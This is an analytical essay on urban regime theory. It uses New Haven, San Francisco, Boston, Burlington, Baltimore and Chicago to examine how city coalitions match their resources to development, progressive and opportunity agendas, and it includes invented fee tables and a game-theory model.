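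The historian Lizabeth Cohen gives Dahl some support in *The Midcentury Battle to Save America's Cities from Crisis*, a Literary Hub extract from her 2019 book. Lee took nearly a year to find anyone willing to chair his commission. In 1957 he and Edward Logue, who ran redevelopment for him, flew two planeloads of local leaders to Pittsburgh to show them what business could do for a city. Logue said years later that he could never find "standup businessmen" in New Haven. Domhoff can answer part of this, because Dahl's own interviews suggest that Lee's circle moved slowly on the commission so that the Chamber wouldn't run everything.

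These accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. New Haven's business leaders seem to have wanted the rebuilding quite badly but hoped that someone else would pay for it. The minutes are good evidence that business leaders wanted the programme, because nobody wrote them for political scientists to read, but poor evidence that those leaders contributed much to it. Domhoff concedes that the leaders couldn't control smaller landowners and shopkeepers, and that most leaders took no active part while Lee's team dealt with Washington.

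By 1972, according to Domhoff, New Haven had received $1,018 in federal renewal grants for each resident, while its nearest competitors, Newark and Boston, had received $453 and $409. In *Cities*, Time magazine treated the city's disproportionate share as a reward for imaginative administration. Domhoff credits Yale's connections, above all Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee who won a Senate seat in 1952 and sat on the committee that oversaw the programme. He points out that Connecticut as a whole also did well, receiving $175 per resident, compared with $110 in Massachusetts and $72 in New Jersey.

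A rough calculation from these figures helps his case. New Haven received 5.8 times its state's average, Newark 6.3 times and Boston 3.7 times. New Haven doesn't look so exceptional when compared with its own state. One mayor's talent can't easily explain why the rest of Connecticut also did well, but the figures don't show that Bush was the reason.

Stone was more interested in why the programme could survive than in who had thought of it. He cited the political scientist Raymond Wolfinger, who had watched Lee from inside city hall. Wolfinger attributed the survival of one major project, Church Street, to four advantages: the technical ability of Lee's team, its skill at publicity, Lee's firm grip on both city hall and the local Democrats, and his alliance with business and Yale. Wolfinger did not list popular demand. Each partner also got something it wanted. Lee had a visible achievement,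 his planners could make their reputations, the party had favours to hand out, and Yale and the downtown businesses improved their surroundings.

Domhoff accepts most of this but thinks it makes the exchange sound too even, because Yale and business received land while poor people lost their homes. He has a point, since Stone explains why the partners cooperated but says little about who would have won if they had disagreed. They agreed on most things, so New Haven can't really settle that question. Dahl's own files contain one small exception. A redevelopment agency official said that the city planned to lease out land in one project, but that the First New Haven National Bank wanted to own its site and would therefore get it.

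### Where the mechanism breaks

Stone put the number of people displaced at a fifth of New Haven's population. QU Journalism's *How New Haven's urban renewal in the 1960s continues to influence the city* gives a lower figure from a 2008 book by Mandi Isaacs Jackson: 22,496 people by 1969, or about 14 per cent of the roughly 160,000 who lived there in 1960. Stone didn't give a source, so it's hard to say why the two differ. Between 1954 and 1966 the city demolished 5,000 homes and replaced them with about 1,500, 793 of them luxury units.

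By then the public was no longer passive. In May 1967 a federal commission on urban problems came to New Haven to learn from its success. Lee told the members that he needed more federal money, better provision for rehousing people and some authority over the suburbs. Then Fred Harris, a local man, spoke uninvited and asked why the commission wasn't listening to the people who lived in the redevelopment areas. Cohen recounts that Harris and his wife had founded a parents' group in 1965 to protest conditions at their children's school. The group won toilet paper, books, fresh paint and a black principal, then campaigned on housing and for a say in redevelopment.

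This complicates the idea that small benefits divide the opposition, because the same concession can placate one group and lead another to conclude that pressure works. The effect probably depends on whether people receive the benefit for cooperating or win it by complaining, as Harris's group had. Even so, Lee kept winning elections until he retired in 1969. Unlike the property owners of Kalamazoo, his opponents had not found a way to vote the programme down.

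The programme also failed at much of what it was meant to do. According to Domhoff, the bet on a revived downtown failed, and New Haven became one of the poorest cities in the United States. The New Haven Independent's *Urban Renewal, Re-Re-Re-Considered* reports Cohen's slightly kinder conclusion that Logue largely messed up there, but that the effort was more idealistic than people remember and not all of it failed. A coalition can therefore be viable in Stone's sense for fifteen years and still not do the city much good. Enough resources will get its projects built, but the projects may not stop people and factories from leaving.

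### When the bankers left

The postwar coalitions relied on business leaders who seemed unable to leave. Richard King Mellon, the financier behind Pittsburgh's rebuilding, explained his commitment by saying, "We can't very well move out the banks." Federal rules made it hard for banks to operate outside their local areas, and department stores had big, expensive buildings downtown.

In *Rethinking the Politics of Downtown Development* (2008), Strom checked what had happened to such companies. She took about 150 firms from the board or membership lists of the leading business organisations in Atlanta, Baltimore and Philadelphia, dated between 1960 and 1970, and looked for them in 2006. Only 26 per cent were still in the city and another 10 per cent were in the suburbs. At least 35 per cent had closed, moved away or been sold to a company based elsewhere, and most of the firms she couldn't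 trace had probably gone too. Philadelphia's organisation had six bank presidents on its board in 1960, and by 2000 none of their banks existed. Of the 13 retailers in the three cities, one was still operating, while all 12 law firms had survived.

She then compared the old lists with the boards of the groups that looked after the three downtowns in 2006. The percentages below come from her counts. The rest of the members were lawyers, other professionals and a few people she couldn't classify.

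| Sector | Atlanta, 1970 and 2006 | Baltimore, 1962 and 2006 | Philadelphia, 1960s and 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 40%, 6% | 36%, 17% | 19%, 14% |
| Other corporations | 52%, 39% | 43%, 6% | 42%, 9% |
| Real estate | 0%, 25% | 7%, 25% | 0%, 27% |
| Nonprofits and education | 0%, 14% | 0%, 14% | 6%, 5% |
| Public officials | 0%, 8% | 0%, 13% | 0%, 2% |

Some of this change comes from how she made the comparison. In Baltimore and Philadelphia the old organisations had turned to regional issues or merged into other bodies, so she had to use different ones for 2006. A group concerned only with downtown will naturally attract property owners there. Atlanta is the fairest test, because the organisation was the same. There the bankers had nearly vanished, but other large corporations still held 39 per cent of the seats. Several of them had begun sending vice-presidents instead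 of chief executives, which suggests that they cared less. The rise of nonprofits doesn't show up in Philadelphia.

The agendas changed along with the people. The Greater Baltimore Committee, which had once pushed for downtown rebuilding, was working on biotechnology, regional transport and support for minority-owned businesses. New downtown projects were more often stadiums, museums, convention centres and flats than offices. Many downtown groups had also come to rely on business improvement districts, in which the law requires property owners to pay for extra cleaning, repairs and marketing. Because every owner must pay, these districts no longer depend on business leaders' sense of civic duty. But they raise money for clean streets and festivals, which are much smaller tasks than rebuilding a city centre.

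Strom suspected that property developers also have a weaker kind of influence than the bankers had. Cities compete for car factories and corporate headquarters, but they rarely compete for a particular developer, who will usually come if there is money to be made. A developer may therefore win a fight over one block without having much say in what the city does overall. Strom presented this as a hypothesis, and two of her cities fit it. In Charlotte, where top corporate leaders still sat on the downtown board, the city had officially adopted several of the board's plans. In Atlanta, the local press was complaining that the business organisation could no longer see its favoured projects through.

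De Socio's results suggest the same. If different kinds of companies are associated with different kinds of regime, a city that loses its banks and gains hospitals might change its agenda too. But the study compared cities with one another rather than following them over time. Companies may also avoid cities whose policies they dislike, in which case the regime would be shaping the business community.

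### Universities, foundations and the "political order"

Universities and hospitals, which are hard to relocate, filled part of the gap. Stone observed that the department store Rich's had once driven development in the lower part of Atlanta's business district, and that by 2015 Georgia State University was doing so around nearby Five Points.

A university is a different sort of partner from a bank. Yale has a large tax-free estate, so its growth takes land off the city's tax rolls. By Domhoff's account, it had an endowment of just over $15 billion in 2005 and had given the city $4.18 million in voluntary payments the year before. *Land and labor in the post industrial university*, which uses Yale as a leading case, calls such institutions "part benefactor and part exploiter" of their cities. What they contribute also depends on who is making demands of them. The city had once wanted Yale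 to bid for Oak Street. Sixty years later, in 2012, candidates backed by the union UNITE HERE came to dominate New Haven's board of aldermen, and Yale agreed to provide most of the money for a programme that trains residents for entry-level jobs.

Stone came to see this as a shift between two periods. From about 1945 to 1980, political and business leaders worked together to rebuild cities physically. Since then, he thought, top leadership has fragmented. Some leaders care mainly about schooling and skills, others want to attract affluent young residents, and many powerful business figures just look for profitable deals. He cited research on San Diego that called its developers "roving bandits". Charitable foundations, universities and hospitals had started many worthwhile projects for poorer neighbourhoods, but usually one at a time and with little connection between them.

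This is why he proposed in 2015 to replace the "regime" with a broader idea, a "multitiered political order". This order would include both the coalition at the top and the arrangements that people with few resources and little attention from city leaders make with schools, police and charities. Stone and Whelan had already argued for looking at cities from the bottom up and for expecting old and new ways of governing to coexist, as the aldermen and the redevelopment agency had in New Haven. *Can Urban Regimes Travel in Time and Space?* goes further and argues that the original theory misses new kinds of actors and issues because it reflects how governments and corporations behaved in industrial America.

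The revision is more realistic but loses some of the 1993 scheme's usefulness. With the earlier scheme, an analyst could ask whether a single coalition had the resources for its single agenda. If a city has several tiers and a dozen partial agendas, it is much less clear whose resources have to match which agenda.

Voters sometimes turned against rebuilding. Besides the veto in Kalamazoo, Strom mentions ballot initiatives that limited downtown development in San Francisco, and mayors elsewhere who won office by promising to move money from downtown to the neighbourhoods. The cities lost their banks as partners, however, because changes in national rules and markets led the banks to merge. Federal money for redevelopment also became scarce in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the change in agendas came from the bankers' departure alone. Still, the remaining partners changed the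 old agenda rather than just scaling it back. They turned to projects that they wanted and could deliver, such as campuses, arts districts and cleaner streets.

Stone saw a dramatic rise in progressive politics in New York, Seattle, Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and New Haven. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the matching rule, which implies that if cities had lost resources, their agendas should have become more modest. Some of these cities' coalitions may turn out to lack the resources to carry out their agendas. Stone also suggested, however, that economically strong cities had more freedom once their tight-knit growth coalitions weakened. The bankers had brought money and connections, but a city that depended on them had to pursue an agenda they would accept.

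## Middle-class progressive regimes: regulating investment without driving it away

A middle-class progressive regime makes private investors accept conditions they would rather avoid. It might require a developer to include cheaper flats, preserve an old building or pay towards public transport. The regime still depends on investors, because these conditions produce nothing unless a project goes ahead.

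Officials therefore have to keep watching what investors do and adjust rewards and penalties until they get an acceptable mix of building and restriction. Stone noted that this takes more compulsion than a development deal does, but the compulsion is limited because investors can put their money elsewhere.

Stone thought that a city's appeal to investors doesn't fully explain why it is progressive, since even declining cities often have districts that investors want, and many very attractive cities impose few restrictions. He was probably right that politics matters too, but a city's appeal to investors still limits how much it can ask of them.

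### How high a fee can a city charge?

In a hypothetical city, developers propose ten office buildings of 100,000 square feet each. Every developer needs a minimum profit to build. The expected surplus above that minimum ranges from $10 per square foot for the weakest project to $100 for the best, in steps of $10. The city charges a fee per square foot to fund affordable housing, and developers cancel any project whose surplus is smaller than the fee.

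| Fee per square foot | Buildings that go ahead | Fee revenue | Balance if each building also earns the city $3m | Balance if each building also costs the city $3m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | $0 | $30m | −$30m |
| $20 | 9 | $18m | $45m | −$9m |
| $40 | 7 | $28m | $49m | $7m |
| $50 | 6 | $30m | $48m | $12m |
| $60 | 5 | $30m | $45m | $15m |
| $70 | 4 | $28m | $40m | $16m |
| $80 | 3 | $24m | $33m | $15m |
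| $100 | 1 | $10m | $13m | $7m |

Revenue rises to $30 million at a fee of $50 or $60, enough to subsidize 150 homes if each needs $200,000. Above $60, the city loses more from cancelled projects than it gains from the higher fee.

A $40 fee raises the same amount as a $70 fee, but the city gets seven buildings instead of four. The extra buildings are an advantage only if each brings in more in other taxes than it costs in services. The best fee in the table is $40 if each building produces a $3 million surplus, and $70 if each produces a $3 million deficit.

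The city also doesn't know how much profit each developer can spare. The developers do, but they all have a reason to say that the fee will ruin them. So the city needs people who can read a developer's accounts and estimate rents and building costs, and they have to redo this work as the market changes. If a downturn cuts every project's spare profit by $40, a $50 fee will raise only $10 million, and no fee will raise more than $12 million.

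Once the city has found a good level for the fee, it needs both expertise and the attentive public that Stone described to defend it. A few developers stand to lose millions, while most of the people who would live in the new homes don't know it yet. A developer who expects the next council to repeal the fee may wait to build. To keep people interested, Stone suggested giving residents seats on oversight boards and choosing goals that are achievable but important enough to care about.

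The example overstates how hard it is to charge developers a fee without losing projects. Developers who know about a fee before they buy a site can offer the landowner less for it, and the landowner can't move the land to another city. A fee that has been in place for years may therefore stop fewer projects than a new one at the same level.

*Fated to Fail* (Clavel and Goldsmith, 2015) describes how Ray Flynn, elected mayor of Boston in 1983, set out to strengthen a "linkage" policy, under which developers of large downtown projects paid into a housing fund according to their floor space. Opponents warned that he would drive development away. Flynn could approve or block eleven large projects, so he waited several months and then offered approval to those that accepted the fee. Some developers agreed and the others soon followed, since their gains would easily cover the cost. The tactic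 showed Flynn what developers could afford, but it relied on their being eager to build. In a weak market, a mayor who held up eleven projects would have found developers less willing to pay.

### San Francisco votes to limit its offices

Developers built 25 million square feet of offices in San Francisco between 1979 and 1984, often with no particular tenant in mind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Downtown S.F. Joins Slow-Growth Ranks*. Opponents had been trying to restrain developers since 1971 by collecting signatures to put their own measures on the ballot. The results below are from a local planning organisation that took part in the debate (SPUR, 1999).

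| Year | What the measure proposed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Limit new downtown buildings to 80 feet | 37% |
| 1972 | A height limit of 160 feet | 43% |
| 1979 | Lower height and bulk limits downtown | 46% |
| 1983 | Make office developers pay the full transport and housing costs of their buildings | 49.4% |
| 1986 | Limit major new development to 475,000 square feet a year | 51.4% |

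The campaigners had little money. In 1979 they spent $35,000 against $500,000 from an alliance of downtown businesses, developers and labour unions. In 1986 their opponents still outspent them four to one. But they pursued the same cause for fifteen years, and even their defeats affected policy. In 1981 the city introduced an informal housing fee on new offices, partly because the campaigners were threatening to put one on the ballot.

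The campaigners also had the skills to check financial claims. In 1980 the Chamber of Commerce commissioned a $100,000 study from a big accounting firm, which concluded that the downtown office district had brought in 50 to 60 per cent more revenue than it cost to serve. David Jones, a campaigner who worked as an administrator at the federal Environmental Protection Agency, noticed that the firm had assigned the district no school costs because it contained no public schools. When he added a share of the costs of schools, parks and the public hospital, the district's costs for 1978–79 rose from $36 million to $94 million, far above the revenue.

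The firm updated its study but kept its method. Jones then applied that method to his own four-unit building and found that it earned the city 10,000 per cent more than it cost. He therefore proposed that the city stop building towers and put up three-storey wooden houses, an idea that newspapers loved.

Jones hadn't proved that towers lose money, because it is debatable how much of a school budget an office district should carry. But the city's own consultants had already concluded in 1979 that downtown's costs might exceed its revenue by as much as 25 per cent. In terms of the invented example, the two sides disagreed about which of the last two columns was correct.

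Jones is close to the kind of person Stone had in mind when he called these regimes middle-class. American local parties are weak and seldom stand for a definite programme, yet American cities have unusual responsibility for planning their own land. In a country with stronger parties, a party might pay people to analyse a planning policy and bring supporters to the hearing, but in American cities civic groups have to find volunteers to do this. Stone thought that middle-class residents were the most likely to have the organisational and technical skills for this work, and that this is why most progressive American cities have a large middle class.

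He added that the middle class is crucial to progressive government even in Paris, which rather weakens his explanation. If French parties are stronger but the middle class matters there too, weak parties can't be the whole reason. Middle-class residents may also care more about the goals on Stone's list, several of which, such as historic preservation and good design, matter less to someone who can't pay the rent.

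### Could the winners govern?

In 1985, the city adopted a cap of 950,000 square feet of offices a year, due to expire after three years, according to SPUR. Developers competed for the first year's allowance, but the planning commission turned them all down because it saw no need for more offices, according to SPUR's *The Making of a Downtown Plan* (1999). The 1986 ballot measure then halved the cap and made it permanent. The alliance behind the measure also helped to elect a progressive mayor, Art Agnos, according to 48 Hills' *The Engardio recall, Yimby urbanist elitism, and the next step*.

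The political scientist Richard DeLeon, who wrote the best-known account of these events, was not convinced that the winners had built a regime. He called what they had an "antiregime" because it worked mainly by stopping others from using power. He thought that to govern, progressive leaders would have to settle the differences among their supporters and form a new partnership with business that was compatible with slow growth. He doubted that small businesses alone could support everything the leaders wanted.

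The coalition's members had different aims. The 1986 measure included planning priorities that protected both affordable housing and neighbourhood character, and the protection of neighbourhood character attracted voters in more conservative districts far from downtown. Those voters could help stop a tower, but some would presumably object just as strongly to a block of cheap flats on their own street. San Franciscans have since used the ballot both to require affordable housing and to restrict building heights, as Metropolitics' *The Cost of Good Intentions* points out, and developers have learned to put their own projects to the voters.

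Domhoff thinks DeLeon announced the growth coalition's defeat far too early. San Francisco had pro-growth mayors for at least 14 years after DeLeon's book appeared in 1992. This is a good objection to the idea that a progressive regime was emerging. It is a weaker objection to the term "antiregime", since a group that can only obstruct will leave the mayor's office to somebody else.

The limit has lasted, although the annual allowance returned to 950,000 square feet. In the 1990s, advisers to Frank Jordan, the mayor after Agnos, suggested repealing it because they thought it was hurting growth. A business writer at the *San Francisco Chronicle* who had opposed the measure in 1986 replied that it had saved the city from a glut of offices. Office vacancy was 11 to 13 per cent in San Francisco and Seattle, which had a similar limit, and 30 per cent or more in cities such as Los Angeles and Denver.

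Building also continued under the limit. San Francisco Planning's *25 Years* reports 26.2 million square feet of additional downtown commercial space between 1985 and 2009, or about a million a year, compared with four or five million a year of offices during the boom. The two figures don't cover exactly the same kinds of building, and recessions must account for some of the slowdown, but the limit clearly didn't drive investors out of the city.

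San Francisco's office limit fits poorly with Stone's claim that a progressive agenda needs everything a development agenda needs and more. The limit needed legal authority and a majority vote, and it passed with 51.4 per cent. It has survived for decades, mostly under mayors who weren't progressives, because refusing a permit takes very few resources. Affordable housing needs money and builders, and the city has had much more trouble providing it.

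One response was a measure, which the city began to implement in 2020, that ties the amount of office space it may approve to the number of affordable homes built there. Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that the city's target was 2,042 affordable homes a year, and that state law required the city to plan for them but not to build them. The new rule gives the city a stronger reason to build. But it penalises office developers for a shortage that most of them can't fix, and the penalty has no effect in a year when nobody wants to build offices.

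The city also requires private housing developers to include affordable homes or pay a fee. Building costs rose by 53.5 per cent between January 2019 and December 2025, while rents stayed slightly below their earlier peak. So in 2023 the city cut the requirements and fees. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Evaluation of Financial Incentives for Housing* (2026) found no measurable increase in housing as a result, although the decline would probably have been worse without the cuts.

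A typical project fell $80,000 to $308,000 per home short of making financial sense. In one sample project, the remaining fees came to roughly $48,000 to $69,000 per home, so abolishing them would probably not have covered the shortfall. Similarly, in the invented fee example, no building goes ahead in a severe enough slump, even at a fee of zero.

The analyst also found that neither of the two responsible departments had tracked whether the cuts were working or how much revenue the city had lost to them. San Francisco is rich and has plenty of professional planners, but it lacked the basic information it needed to set the fee well. The "development expertise" on Stone's list seems to depend a lot on whether anyone asks for this kind of information, though Stone treats it as something a city either has or doesn't.

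In 2026 the city began looking for another source of money. The Real Deal (2026) reported in April that Saki Bailey of the San Francisco Community Land Trust would accept a temporary cut in the requirement, but only if the city found dedicated funding. In July, according to Mission Local (2026), the city cut the requirement to 5 per cent. The board of supervisors (the city council) also voted 11–0 to put a larger housing fund on the November ballot. The fund would take a share of future growth in property tax revenue and rise to $125 million a year. The city kept its goal of affordable housing, but under this plan taxpayers in general would supply much of the money it had once hoped to get from developers.

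### What lasted in Burlington and Santa Monica

Smaller cities have kept progressives in office for much longer. Burlington, Vermont, elected Bernie Sanders as mayor in 1981, and progressives then ran the city almost continuously for three decades. By 2012 the city claimed that 17 per cent of its housing was permanently affordable. Clavel and Goldsmith consider Burlington the most remarkable American case of a broad progressive programme combined with a long time in power.

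Part of the explanation is the city's housing policy. The city helped set up community land trusts, nonprofit organisations that keep ownership of the land and limit the resale price of the homes on it. Someone has to pay for the land at the start, but the home then stays cheap for later buyers. An annual fee on developers, by contrast, raises money only while they are building, and a new council can cut it.

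Burlington also helped to create some of its own business partners by supporting locally owned firms and helping them form associations. These firms had less money than a national developer but were probably less likely to leave. DeLeon doubted that San Francisco could rely on small businesses alone. He may have been right about a city with a large financial district, where small firms would have had to replace much more investment than in Burlington.

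In Santa Monica, California, voters passed strong rent control in 1979, and progressives won a majority on the council two years later. Santa Monicans for Renters' Rights, a tenants' organisation, dominated city politics for decades and did much of what Stone thought American parties were too weak to do. Rent control needs very little public money because landlords pay for it through lower rents. Landlords can't move existing buildings out of the city, but investors can still decline to put up new ones.

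The organisation seems to have made the difference. In Boston, the previous administration had all but abolished rent control. Flynn failed to restore it, even though he was a popular progressive mayor with enough leverage over developers to win his linkage fee.

### Could cities own more of the investment themselves?

So far the investors have mostly been private, and the city has had to bargain with them. David Imbroscio, a political scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in the late 1990s that regime theory wrongly treated this division of labour between government and the market as fixed, when cities could change it. His *Reconstructing city politics* explored three alternative economic strategies, including city-owned businesses and development led by community organisations.

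If a city owned the office building in the fee example, it could collect the rent itself and would not need to guess the developer's profit. Nobody could threaten to cancel the project. In *From redistribution to ownership*, Imbroscio (2013) later made the general argument that liberal urban policy relies too much on redistributing money after others have earned it, and that spreading ownership of productive assets would be a better route to equality.

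Imbroscio believed that ending injustice in cities required changing the regime. In *The necessity of urban regime change*, Imbroscio (1998) complained that Stone seemed to think cities could manage without such a change. This reading is slightly odd, because Stone had written in 1993 that fighting urban poverty requires "appropriate regimes". They probably meant different things by regime change. Stone meant new partners with a new agenda, while Imbroscio also meant changing who owns the economy.

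Stone replied that the obstacles are not only economic. A plan for city-owned businesses or cooperatives still needs people who will work together to carry it out, often for years, and he thought Imbroscio had not connected his ideas to political action. In *Overcoming the neglect of economics in urban regime theory*, Imbroscio (2003) argued instead that regime theorists had never examined economic questions systematically, which left them with little to recommend.

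Public ownership would not remove the need for outside resources either. A city that builds its own offices usually has to borrow, so it needs lenders instead of developers, and it bears the loss if the building stays empty. Ownership changes which resources the city needs and who holds them. That may be a big improvement, but the matching rule still applies.

Stone mentioned that New York's long-running progressive housing policy rested partly on money from labour unions. This supports Imbroscio, because it shows that large sums for housing can come from organisations that aren't businesses. But Stone used the example to argue that non-business investors may lack experience and so be harder to work with. Union leaders may also prefer homes for members to homes for the poorest residents. The case suggests that a city can replace bankers' money if it has another rich organisation nearby, but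 few American cities have had unions as wealthy as New York's.

The political scientist Joel Rast tested the disagreement more directly by studying Chicago, where Harold Washington became the first black mayor in 1983. Washington's supporters wanted "jobs, not real estate", meaning that the city should help its remaining factories instead of concentrating on downtown offices. Washington put Robert Mier, a planning professor, in charge of economic development, and the number of neighbourhood organisations with city funding rose from a few dozen to over 100. Some of these organisations joined the Local Industrial Retention Initiative, under which the city paid them to visit small manufacturers and help the firms stay open.

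Rast found partial support for Imbroscio. The owners of small factories were not obvious allies for a progressive mayor, and many had never worked together. The new policy gave them a reason to organise alongside workers and neighbourhood groups, and this alliance outlived Washington, who died in 1987. Richard M. Daley, a later mayor, at first opposed special districts that kept housing out of industrial areas, but he came to support them and hired the districts' main advocate. A different idea about the economy can therefore help to create the partners needed to carry it out, although Stone's criticism had made this sound unlikely.

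But Rast also concluded that such ideas fail without the patient coalition-building that Stone described, and later events support him. From about 1995 city hall turned back towards property development, and the industrial groups had neglected their political support while they were on good terms with the mayor. They still existed in 2016, when the City of Chicago's *Industrial Corridor Modernization Initiative* consulted them about changing the rules for industrial land. A year later the council abolished the first of the protected districts and shrank three others (Vance, 2017, *North Branch Industrial Corridor would dissolve, revert to previous zoning districts*).

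Chicago's experience can't settle the argument about ownership, because the factories stayed in private hands. The city came closest to changing that with its steel mills. Ann Markusen, an economist who directed research for Mayor Washington's steel task force, concluded in 1985 that the industry could still have a future, and her findings pointed towards public help in financing at least one mill. The task force decided not to go that far, although cities had used public money and legal powers in a similar way to clear land for offices. Inland Steel, the only big steel company with its headquarters in Chicago, never formally joined the task force.

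## Lower-class opportunity regimes: why mass involvement is the hardest resource to build

A lower-class opportunity regime would try to get good jobs for people who have never had one, whereas saving a steel mill protects people who already have jobs. Stone said such a regime would provide, among other things, better schooling and job training, easier travel to work, and more chances to own a home or a business. He meant these for poor residents as a class, so helping a few talented teenagers leave a poor neighbourhood wouldn't count.

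He called regimes of this type largely hypothetical because he was extrapolating from the experience of a few communities and could point to no American city that clearly had one. He saw hints in Baltimore, where a community organisation called BUILD had gained a place in the governing coalition. He also thought a few cities, including Chicago under Harold Washington, had moved in this direction at times.

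Lower-class opportunity regimes are rare partly because they offer politicians little. The work would take many years, and Stone thought American local politics mostly served the careers of individual officeholders, who need quicker results. A mayor who improves the prospects of today's six-year-olds will probably have left office before any of them looks for work.

The people who stand to benefit may not push very hard either. Stone quoted Machiavelli's warning that anyone who introduces a new order makes enemies of those who did well under the old one and gets only lukewarm support from those who might do well under the new. People don't believe in new things until they have experienced them, but an opportunity regime needs thousands of them to act on the promise of benefits they have not yet seen.

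### Why "opportunity expansion"?

Stone avoided the word "redistribution" because it suggests that one group can gain only what another loses. If a programme trains an unemployed nineteen-year-old as an electrician, she gains a wage, her employer gains a worker and the city gains a taxpayer. Stone also wanted to treat poor residents as more than people with a claim on services.

This is partly a matter of presentation, since employers will more readily join a programme they expect to profit from. But the distinction is real for some opportunities and doubtful for others, and Stone claimed only that the programmes "need not be zero-sum". A city with a shortage of electricians can train more of them, and only taxpayers bear the expense. If a selective college with 500 places admits 50 more poor students, 50 other applicants lose out. Even where everyone gains eventually, somebody has to pay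 for the training first.

### Offers that nobody uses and effort that nobody rewards

Stone thought the most difficult task was to get employers and colleges to offer real opportunities and, at the same time, get poor residents to take them up. Residents' expectations won't change if there are few opportunities, and the institutions will withdraw their offers or turn to something else if few people use them.

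He thought that low expectations were a response to experience. He disliked the phrase "culture of poverty", which partly blames poor people for their caution, when the conditions that made them cautious mostly remain. A student whose older cousins finished school and still can't find steady work has decent evidence that studying doesn't lead to a steady job. An employer who held twenty jobs open last year and found four suitable applicants also has evidence for expecting few this year.

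The problem Stone described can be written as a simple game with invented numbers. Suppose a good job is worth 5 to a student, and the years of study needed to qualify for it reduce her payoff by 3. An employer who reserves a job for a local graduate gains 3 if a qualified one takes it and loses 2 if it stays empty.

| | Employer reserves a job | Employer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Student makes the effort** | Student +2, employer +3 | Student −3, employer 0 |
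| **Student doesn't** | Student 0, employer −2 | Student 0, employer 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes. If the employer reserves a job and the student works for it, neither can do better by changing course alone. The same is true if the employer reserves nothing and the student makes no effort. Both prefer the first outcome, but neither can reach it alone. Game theorists call this problem a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all trust one another to stay at their posts.

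Each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If p is the student's estimate of the chance that the job is real, effort pays when 2p is greater than 3(1 − p), or when p is above 60 per cent. By the same reasoning, the employer will reserve a job only if it thinks the chance that a qualified graduate will take it is above 40 per cent. A city where each side expects the other not to follow through can stay stuck for decades, even though nobody in it is lazy or hostile.

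### How large and how fast?

Stone thought that a city didn't have to create all the opportunities at once, but that it had to act on a large enough scale, and quickly enough, to change how poor residents saw their prospects. He didn't specify the scale or speed required. A slightly larger version of the game shows why both matter.

In a hypothetical school district, 1,000 students reach their final years of school each year. Of these, 200 have enough help at home to work hard whatever happens. Another 600 will work hard only if they put their chance of getting a job at 60 per cent or more, and the last 200 never will. The first class puts the chance at 10 per cent. Each later class looks at the share of the previous year's hard workers who got a job, and moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards that figure.

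If everyone who makes the effort gets a job, the estimates for the first four classes are 10, 33, 49 and 62 per cent. The fourth class is therefore the first in which 800 students try.

| Jobs reserved each year | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | Half of the 200 who try get a job. Estimates creep towards 50 per cent and never reach 60. |
| 200 | Everyone who tries gets a job for three years. In the fourth year 800 students compete for 200 jobs, and the next class's estimate drops to 53 per cent. |
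| 1,000 | Everyone who tries gets a job, but 800 jobs stay empty in each of the first three years. In the fourth year 800 students fill most of them. |
| 200 for three years, then 800 | Every job has a taker, and 800 students a year try from the fourth year on. |

The smallest programme, which offers what Stone dismissed as scattered chances to compete for a restricted set of positions, could run for thirty years without changing anyone's mind. The second programme does change minds, but then disappoints most of the people it has persuaded.

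The programme with 1,000 jobs works if employers can wait. In each of the first three years, they gain 600 from the jobs they fill and lose 1,600 on the empty ones, a net loss of 1,000. From the fourth year, they gain 2,000 a year. Employers who review the programme after two years will probably cancel it. Money from outside the city could cover their early losses, so it would be most valuable at the start, when the programme looks like a failure.

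The last option avoids these losses but is hard to carry out. The number of students who try stays at 200 for three years. Employers then have to expand from 200 jobs to at least 480, enough for 60 per cent of the 800 students who are about to try, before any rise in applications justifies it. In practice nobody could time this so well, so a city would have to accept some unfilled jobs or some disappointed students.

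A city can also reduce the burden on students. If tutoring and paid work experience lower the student's burden from 3 to 2, she needs only a 40 per cent chance of a job, and the third class reaches the tipping point instead of the fourth. Stone thought students would need encouragement through their families and friends as well as individually, which would presumably have a similar effect.

The game applies only if employers gain from hiring these graduates. An employer who can fill the job just as well with applicants from the suburbs has no reason to reserve it for them, however hard the local students work. The two sides' interests then conflict, and better information won't resolve that. The city would have to make employers take part, for example by requiring local hiring in its contracts.

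Requirements on employers, like a progressive city's rules for developers, need residents who will check that they are obeyed. Stone thought that poor residents start with fewer of the skills and organisations for this than middle-class residents. Mass involvement is therefore needed both to use the programmes and to defend them, and nobody can secure the participation of several thousand teenagers by signing an agreement.

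### Boston, Baltimore and Chicago

School compacts try to make the employers' side of the bargain believable by guaranteeing jobs, or money for college, to students who finish school. The best-known compact began in Boston in 1982, when employers promised to hire the city's graduates and the school system promised better attendance, better test scores and fewer dropouts.

Boston's economy was booming and its employers needed workers, so they kept their promise. But the dropout rate didn't fall as the schools had said it would. In 1988 business leaders refused to renew the agreement until the schools accepted further reforms, and the two sides signed a new version the following year. Boston had the jobs, but its schools couldn't prepare enough students for them. The employers threatened to withdraw, as Stone's argument would suggest, but they used the threat to bargain and stayed.

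Baltimore had an organisation with a large following among poor and working-class residents, the resource Boston most lacked. This was BUILD, a federation mainly of black churches. In the mid-1980s it reached an agreement with the school system and the city's main business group that gave graduates with good attendance preference for jobs. Help with college costs came later.

Baltimore's churches could fill a hall and get politicians to listen, but they had much less influence over what kinds of jobs the city created. Stone, drawing on research by the political scientist Marion Orr, noted that the city had spent years turning its harbour over to conventions and tourism while neglecting its schools. Many of the jobs open to graduates were badly paid service work, and Stone had insisted that dead-end jobs wouldn't make an opportunity real. BUILD later turned to wages, and in 1994 it won a law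 requiring city contractors to pay a living wage. This helped people in bad jobs without giving them better ones.

BUILD is good evidence that poor residents can develop civic capacity (the ability of organised residents and groups to act together on a public problem). It also suggests that civic capacity is not the only thing missing.

In Chicago, Washington had the support of mobilised voters and a network of neighbourhood organisations, and he used these organisations to help small factories keep jobs in the city. But he lacked control of his own government for most of his time in office. Opponents held 29 of the 50 seats on the city council and blocked many of his appointments until special elections in 1986 gave him control. He died in November 1987, about eighteen months later. The invented school district takes longer than that to reach its turning point, even though every employer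 in it keeps every promise.

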